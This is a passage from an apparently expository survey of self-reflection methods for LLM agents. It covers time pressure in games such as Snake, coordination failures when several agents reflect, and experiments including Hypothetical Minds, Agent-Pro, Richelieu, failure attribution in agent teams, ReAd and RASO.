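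A reflection written during a trial takes time in the same way, however, so a simple model can show when it is worth the delay. Let q be the chance of success if the agent acts at once, and r the chance if it reflects first and nothing relevant changes in the meantime. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the world is still the same after T seconds with probability e^(−λT). Assuming that any change ruins the plan, reflection helps only if

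r · e^(−λT) > q.

Suppose reflection raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and something relevant changes once a minute on average. The agent can then reflect for about 24 seconds, or about 2,400 tokens at 100 tokens per second, before the delay cancels the benefit. This limit applies only to thinking that delays an action, so an agent that has finished its deliveries for the day can reflect on them for longer.

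Training can teach a model to manage this trade-off. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the games Snake and Frogger. They started with a version trained in games that waited for each move, then added one change at a time. The columns show how many tokens the model could write before the game of Snake moved on, and the scores are shares of the available reward:

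| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Games that don't wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations added during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure increased gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

After training in games that paused while it reasoned, the model could barely play games that kept running. The harness in the third row addresses the problem that sent the snake into the wall by inserting each new position into the model's reasoning as it appears, so the model can revise its move before acting. This helped greatly at 200 tokens per step, but it helped little at 50 until the model had also been trained under gradually increasing time pressure. On a version of Snake it hadn't practised, the fully trained model scored 0.89 at 200 tokens per step but only 0.60 at 50.

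The fully trained model also matched or beat a version that acted without any reasoning, even at the highest speed, so reasoning can still be useful under time pressure. But it had to be very short. At 50 tokens per step, writing a Reflexion note of a few sentences would take up the time for one or two of the snake's moves.

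## Does reflection still help when other agents act and learn too?

Sharing an environment with other agents adds two problems for reflection. First, when a team fails, someone has to work out whose action caused the failure, or the lesson may go to the wrong agent. Second, a lesson about how other agents behave becomes outdated when they change. For example, a driver who plans around another driver's usual route may find the next day that the other driver has changed routes too.

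Suppose several agents use Reflexion, and let mᵢ be agent i's memory and m₋ᵢ the memories of all the others. Agent i's expected result, Rᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), depends on both. When the agent replaces mᵢ with mᵢ′, it implicitly assumes that Rᵢ(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ) is higher than Rᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ). But if the others also reflect and update their memories to m₋ᵢ′, its expected result in the next trial is Rᵢ(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ′), which can be lower than Rᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) even if the agent diagnosed its own failure correctly.

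### Two agents and two doors

As an illustration, suppose two agents must leave a room through different doors, A and B, without talking to each other. In the first trial both choose A and fail. Each can correctly conclude that it would have succeeded by choosing B. If each agent then switches with probability q, independently of the other, they succeed when exactly one of them switches, which has probability

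q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

| After the failure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Both follow the lesson "choose B" | 0 |
| Each tosses a coin | 1/2 |
| Someone tells only one of them to switch | 1 |

In the last row, the first agent always switches (q₁ = 1) and the second never does (q₂ = 0), so the general formula q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) gives 1.

If both agents follow the lesson, they meet at door B, write "choose A", and meet at door A again. If each agent follows its note only 90% of the time, they still succeed in just 18% of trials, while two agents without memory that choose at random succeed in half. Two copies of the same model with similar prompts are especially likely to get stuck this way, because they tend to write the same note.

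The agents need to coordinate their changes, for example by taking fixed roles or by letting only one of them revise its memory after each failure. A more accurate diagnosis wouldn't solve the problem, because both notes were already correct about the trial they described.

### Why lessons about others expire sooner

If a lesson depends on three other agents, each with a 5% chance of changing before each trial, it still holds after k trials with probability 0.95³ᵏ. This probability falls below half after five trials, compared with 14 for a lesson that depends on a single rule with the same chance of changing.

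Even this is too optimistic if the other agents reflect, because they rewrite their memories after a failure rather than at random times. The first agent writes its lesson at that same point, so the lesson can be out of date before the agent first uses it, as happened with the doors.

A lesson also lasts longer when it describes the rule behind an opponent's moves rather than a single move. Suppose an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always chooses whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. After the agent plays rock, the opponent plays paper. The lesson "this opponent plays paper" holds for only one round, but an agent that learns "this opponent plays whatever beats my last move" can win every round by playing scissors, then paper, then rock, and so on, for as long as the opponent keeps the rule.

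### Several critics for one agent

Some methods with "multi-agent" in their names avoid both problems, because the additional agents only comment on an answer to a static task. One is *MAR* (Multi-Agent Reflexion), in which Ozer, Wu and colleagues (2025) first repeated Reflexion's experiments. On 100 HotPotQA questions, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with ReAct and 44% with Reflexion after five trials, a smaller gain than Shinn and colleagues had reported. Ozer and colleagues found that the reflections often restated the faulty reasoning, and that new programs often contained the same bug as the old ones.

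Suspecting that one model was doing too many jobs, researchers replaced the single reflection with a discussion among several critics, all copies of the same model with different instructions. After a failed attempt, each critic writes a diagnosis. For example, a "verifier" is told to demand evidence for each claim, and a "skeptic" is told to look for other explanations. The critics respond to each other for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their views into one note for the next attempt. With GPT-3.5 in every role, this raised scores from 44% to 47% on HotPotQA and from 76.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval.

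Three more correct answers out of 100 could easily be luck, and the HumanEval gain is about ten programs. MAR also uses far more computation than Reflexion. With four critics each writing a diagnosis and one reply, MAR makes eight model calls before the judge writes anything, while an ordinary reflection takes one.

In the test by Huang and colleagues, debate among copies of a model scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine answers in total, while a vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. One likely reason is that voting works best when the answers are independent, and copies that read each other's reasoning can adopt each other's mistakes.

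Training can make the critic more useful. In *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, Yuan and Xie (2025) trained one model to solve maths problems and another to criticise its solutions. They scored each piece of criticism by how often the solver's next answer was right, a simple form of credit assignment between the two models. On 500 MATH problems, a pair based on Ministral, a small open model, got 58.2% right with its first answer and 63.2% with a vote over five successive answers. Pairs based on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 gained 2.6 and 1.6 points. These gains reflect both the criticism and the voting. A single model trained to do both jobs had more trouble with the harder problems, which is some evidence for separate roles.

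COPPER (Bo and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model that reflects. *RASO*, a 2026 paper on automated pricing by Niu, Zhang and colleagues, describes COPPER as extending an earlier single-agent method to collaborating agents. These methods work on static tasks, so we can learn little from their results about environments that agents share.

### Reflexion against other players

The most direct test of Reflexion in a shared world uses Melting Pot, a collection of small multiplayer games. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-4 agents: a ReAct agent, a Reflexion agent, and the paper's own method, also called Hypothetical Minds, which tries to work out the other players' strategies.

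In Running With Scissors, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors and then duel. The game has two-player and eight-player versions. In the cooking game, two players on opposite sides of a divided kitchen have to make soup together. The fourth game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains from betraying the other in any one meeting, but both do better if they keep cooperating.

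Each game has several scenarios with different preset players. The agent played five episodes of each scenario and had to work out the other players' strategies during the episode, so its reflections were about earlier moves and not earlier trials. The table gives the average score over all scenarios of a game. The games use different units, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Game | Scenarios | ReAct | Reflexion | Hypothetical Minds |
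|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 9 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 44.9 |
| Running With Scissors, eight players | 8 | −1.9 | 2.7 | 14.3 |
| Cooking | 3 | 287.8 | 364.5 | 518.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 40.8 |

Reflexion did better than ReAct in three of the four games. In the two-player version of Running With Scissors, its lead is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Cross and colleagues gave both agents the same basic prompts and module for choosing actions, which makes this fairly good evidence that reflection can help when another agent is also acting. Reflexion also cost more, about $8 per episode of that game compared with $6 for ReAct.

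But the benefit disappeared against players that reacted to the agent. In Running With Scissors, one opponent always played whatever beat the agent's last move. Reflexion scored −3.5 against it and ReAct −2.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, one partner played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. Reflexion scored 33.9 with this partner, slightly less than ReAct's 35.8, while Hypothetical Minds scored 52.5.

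The agents without a model of the other player often got stuck in a cycle with tit-for-tat partners. One player betrayed the other, then went back to cooperating just as the other retaliated, which prompted another betrayal. Like the agents at the doors, each player was responding to a move that the other had already abandoned. Reflexion did much better against an opponent that might change its strategy once, after two duels, regardless of what the agent did. In that scenario, Reflexion scored 30.9 and ReAct scored 12.8.

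### Keeping a lesson only while it predicts

Hypothetical Minds treats a lesson about another player as a hypothesis that can fail. In Running With Scissors, it works as follows:

1. After a duel, GPT-4 writes a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy.
2. It predicts the opponent's next choice separately under the new hypothesis and under each of the best older ones, up to five.
3. After the next duel, the harness compares each prediction with what the opponent did. It sets r to 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and updates the hypothesis's value V to V + 0.3(r − V).
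4. When a value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis and stops writing new ones until the value falls below 0.7 again. If no hypothesis has reached 0.7, it uses the latest one.

A hypothesis that starts at zero and predicts correctly each time reaches values of 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it needs four correct predictions in a row to qualify. A single mistake disqualifies it, since even a value of 1 falls to 1 + 0.3(−1 − 1) = 0.4. A Reflexion note, by contrast, stays in the prompt until newer notes replace it, even if it has stopped being true.

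Cross and colleagues tested parts of the method separately in the two-player game. Scores improved when they added the check on predictions, and improved further when GPT-4 could see the best earlier hypotheses while writing new ones. Every version with both the check and the prompts about the opponent's strategy averaged more than 10 points in all nine scenarios. With the check but without those prompts, the agent still did well against adaptive opponents but had trouble with ones that never changed.

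Not all of the lead over Reflexion comes from modelling the opponent. Hypothetical Minds also writes a high-level plan before choosing its actions, which Reflexion does not. PlanReAct, an agent that plans this way but forms no hypotheses, averaged 12.8 in the two-player game, well below Hypothetical Minds' 44.9. But against the opponent that countered the agent's last move, PlanReAct scored 21.1 and Hypothetical Minds 23.2, a difference too small to be meaningful with only five episodes each.

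The method also depends on opponents keeping the same strategy long enough for the agent to test its hypothesis. Even the adaptive players in Melting Pot follow preset rules, so a correct hypothesis about those rules stays correct. An opponent that reflected after each loss could change strategy before the agent had made four correct predictions about the old one.

### Poker against players who don't learn

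Poker adds luck and hidden cards. *Agent-Pro* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in limit Texas Hold'em against GPT-3.5 and two programs trained by reinforcement learning. None of these opponents learned during the test.

After a lost hand, Agent-Pro reviews what it believed about its own position and the other players. It then writes guidelines for its play and a description of each opponent's style. It tests each new guideline by replaying the same hand against the same opponents, and keeps the guideline only if its score improves. Guidelines that pass are tested again on new hands, where the four players rotate through every set of cards and every position, for a total of 16 arrangements, so that nobody benefits from better cards.

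These are average winnings in chips over 1,600 games:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | −1.1 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| ReAct | −0.3 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Method labelled Reflexion | −1.5 | 1.2 | −2.6 |
| Agent-Pro without learning | −0.1 | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| Agent-Pro | 1.2 | 4.3 | −1.4 |

The method labelled Reflexion did worse than the plain model in every column. It only checked a move before playing it, so these scores are evidence against reviewing moves in advance. The last two rows are a better test of reflection. Learning from past hands added 1.3 chips with GPT-3.5, 1.6 with GPT-4 and 0.4 with Llama-2-70B.

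Agent-Pro learns by reflecting and by searching for the best guidelines, and both rely on opponents that stay the same. A replay shows whether a guideline would have worked against the players as they were. Agent-Pro learned to bluff cautious opponents into folding, but a cautious player who reviewed those hands might start to call the bluffs. Like the results against fixed programs in Gomoku, these results show that an agent can learn to beat certain opponents, but they don't show whether it can keep ahead of opponents that also learn.

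### Diplomacy against copies of itself

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a world in which everyone learns. Its agent plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate before each move, but they can break their promises. The agent judges which countries are friends or enemies and proposes a short-term goal. It then checks its memory of similar situations and revises the goal if similar goals led to poor results. Finally, it negotiates, estimates whether the other players are lying, and moves.

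Copies of Richelieu play all seven countries to fill this memory without records of human games, so each copy faces opponents that also change as they gain experience. The agent treats judgements about a particular player's honesty as short-term and doesn't store them in long-term memory. It keeps updating its evaluation of a past goal as the game develops, but stops when it adopts a fundamentally different goal, so later decisions don't affect the evaluation of the old one.

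Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu outperformed Cicero, a Diplomacy system from Meta that learned from human games. That comparison doesn't isolate reflection, because Richelieu also differs from Cicero in how it negotiates, plans and remembers. Guan and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from self-play, since new games increasingly resemble old ones and the agent may retrieve several nearly identical memories. If all seven players are copies with the same habits, the agent may learn to exploit habits that other players don't have.

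### Who caused the team's failure?

A team that shares a single score first has to find out which member went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They collected 184 failed attempts by 127 agent teams at questions that required web searches and other tools. All but one of the teams came from a program that designs a team for each question. The exception was Magentic-One, a carefully built team of five specialists, one of which browses the web.

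They define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new trajectory τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The action was a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a trajectory contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts applied this definition by reading the records and agreeing on the cause of each failure. This took them about 84 hours, and they were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their judgements.

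GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it saw an error, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining record contained the error. These are the percentages it got right without knowing the correct answer to the team's question, which is the usual situation for an agent reflecting on its own work:

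| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole record at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole record was the best way to identify the agent, but it found the right one in only 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the step was right in 14.2%. Both figures are averages over runs with and without access to the correct answer, which helped somewhat. For the generated teams, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step.

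Reasoning models were not clearly better. When diagnosing Magentic-One's failures, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right agent in at most 56.9% of cases, and OpenAI's o1 identified the right step in at most 13.8%. Accuracy also fell as the records got longer, and attempts to find the exact step almost always failed in records with more than 90 steps.

A team that wrote its lessons from such verdicts would often correct the wrong agent. An agent that did its part well but was blamed may write a lesson that replaces a good habit with a bad one. The verdicts are more useful in aggregate. When Zhang and colleagues added them up over all of Magentic-One's failures, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, though it wouldn't explain any particular failure.

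These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Another method for attributing faults, RAFFLES, appeared later in 2025 and is cited in *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026).

### Measuring what each agent contributed

Instead of asking a language model who was to blame, a team can estimate how much each action changed its prospects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, do this with a method called ReAd. They train a small network, the critic, on recorded attempts to predict the total reward that the team can still expect. Suppose the agents choose their actions one after another. Let Qᵏ be the expected reward once the first k agents have chosen, averaged over what the remaining agents might do. The contribution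 of agent k is then

Aᵏ = Qᵏ − Qᵏ⁻¹.

An agent's contribution is the difference between the result of its actual choice and the average result of the choices it could have made. These contributions add up to the difference between the team's chosen plan and its average plan.

In the two-door example, if both agents choose at random, they succeed half the time on average, so Q⁰ = 1/2. When the first agent chooses A, the chance of success is still 1/2, so its contribution is zero. When the second also chooses A, the chance falls to zero, so its contribution is −1/2. ReAd therefore assigns all the blame to the second agent. If one agent moves first and the other can't see its choice, the definition of a decisive error assigns the blame to the first agent instead. Changing either choice would have prevented the failure, so both are decisive errors, and the rule selects the earlier one.

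Both agents made the same mistake, so neither verdict is more accurate about who was at fault. Either verdict is still useful, because it leads only one agent to change, which is enough to solve the problem. A team that needs to coordinate may therefore benefit more from a consistent rule for assigning blame than from a perfectly fair one.

ReAd uses these estimates before the agents act. In one version, GPT-4-Turbo proposes an action for each agent in turn. If the critic predicts that an action will contribute too little, GPT-4-Turbo receives the score and proposes another. A second version, ReAd-J, scores a plan for the whole team at once by comparing it with a plan in which every agent waits.

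Zhang and colleagues compared ReAd-J with ReAct and Reflexion, using GPT-4-Turbo for all three. In Overcooked, another cooking game, two agents had to deliver a soup within 20 or 25 steps. ReAct and Reflexion failed in all 20 runs, while ReAd-J succeeded in seven. The robot tasks, such as making a sandwich with two arms, were easier. Over 14 tasks with ten runs each, ReAct succeeded in 80% of runs and Reflexion in 83%, a difference of four runs. On the hardest sweeping task, ReAct succeeded in four of ten runs, Reflexion in three and ReAd-J in eight.

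Reflection therefore added almost nothing to ReAct here, while the critic's scores helped on the hard tasks. But ReAd had an important advantage, because only its critic had been trained on data from these tasks. The tests also avoid the main difficulty of the two doors, because in all three methods a single model with a full view of the world planned for every agent. No agent had to guess what a partner would do, and no partner had a separate memory to rewrite.

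The same paper includes a small test of outdated information. While two robots were making a sandwich, Zhang and colleagues reset the scene after three steps without telling the model, so its record of earlier moves no longer matched the table. The version of ReAd that plans for one agent at a time still finished in all ten runs. RoCo, in which the robots discuss their plans and receive feedback from the simulator, finished in none, though it finished in five when its prompt described the reset. ReAd's critic evaluated each proposed action against the current state of the table, which gave the model a way to detect that its history was wrong.

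### Setting prices with a team of agents

The RASO paper applies credit assignment to a business task, setting discounts and advertising budgets for products on an online shopping platform. Its agents all use Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. One agent diagnoses how a product is selling, another gathers specialised information, and a third decides what to do. Before the decision takes effect, a reflection agent criticises the reasoning and the team revises it. The deciding agent must state its reasons as explicit rules, such as a maximum discount for products already cheaper than their competitors, so the reflection agent can reject one rule and keep the rest.

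To train the reflection agent, Niu and colleagues first let the team decide without any reflection and score the result. They then generate several different reflections on the same case, let the team revise its decision after each, and measure how much the score changes. If R₀ is the score without reflection and Rₖ the score after reflection k, the reflection's contribution is

ΔRₖ = Rₖ − R₀.

This measure is counterfactual because it compares the same case with and without the reflection. Training favours reflections that improve both estimated future sales and the quality of the team's reasoning.

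However, ΔRₖ measures what a reflection contributed, not which agent made the original mistake. To find that agent, the method has a language model rate the diagnosis, the logic of the decision, and whether the action follows the stated rules. Niu and colleagues assume that the agent with the lowest rating caused the problem, and train the reflection agent to criticise it. This assumption needs checking, because GPT-4o did poorly at identifying the agents at fault in other teams.

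On 20,000 past decisions, the estimated value was 0.85 for an agent that reasoned step by step without reflection, 0.98 for Reflexion and 1.16 for RASO. RASO reached 1.11 without any training of its reflection agent, so most of its lead over Reflexion doesn't come from credit assignment. Training on estimated sales alone raised the value to 1.13, and adding the ratings of each agent's role raised it to 1.16. These estimates come from a network trained to predict sales from the platform's records. The same network helped train RASO's reflection agent, so RASO, unlike Reflexion, had been trained to score well on it.

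Niu and colleagues also ran a one-week live test, which avoids that problem. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, RASO increased the value of sales by 1.34% and the return on investment by 5.81%. This is valuable evidence from a real market, where other sellers set their own prices, but the test didn't include Reflexion. A week may also be too short to show how competitors respond. If a lower price works because rivals haven't noticed it, the lesson to cut prices will become less useful once they cut theirs too.
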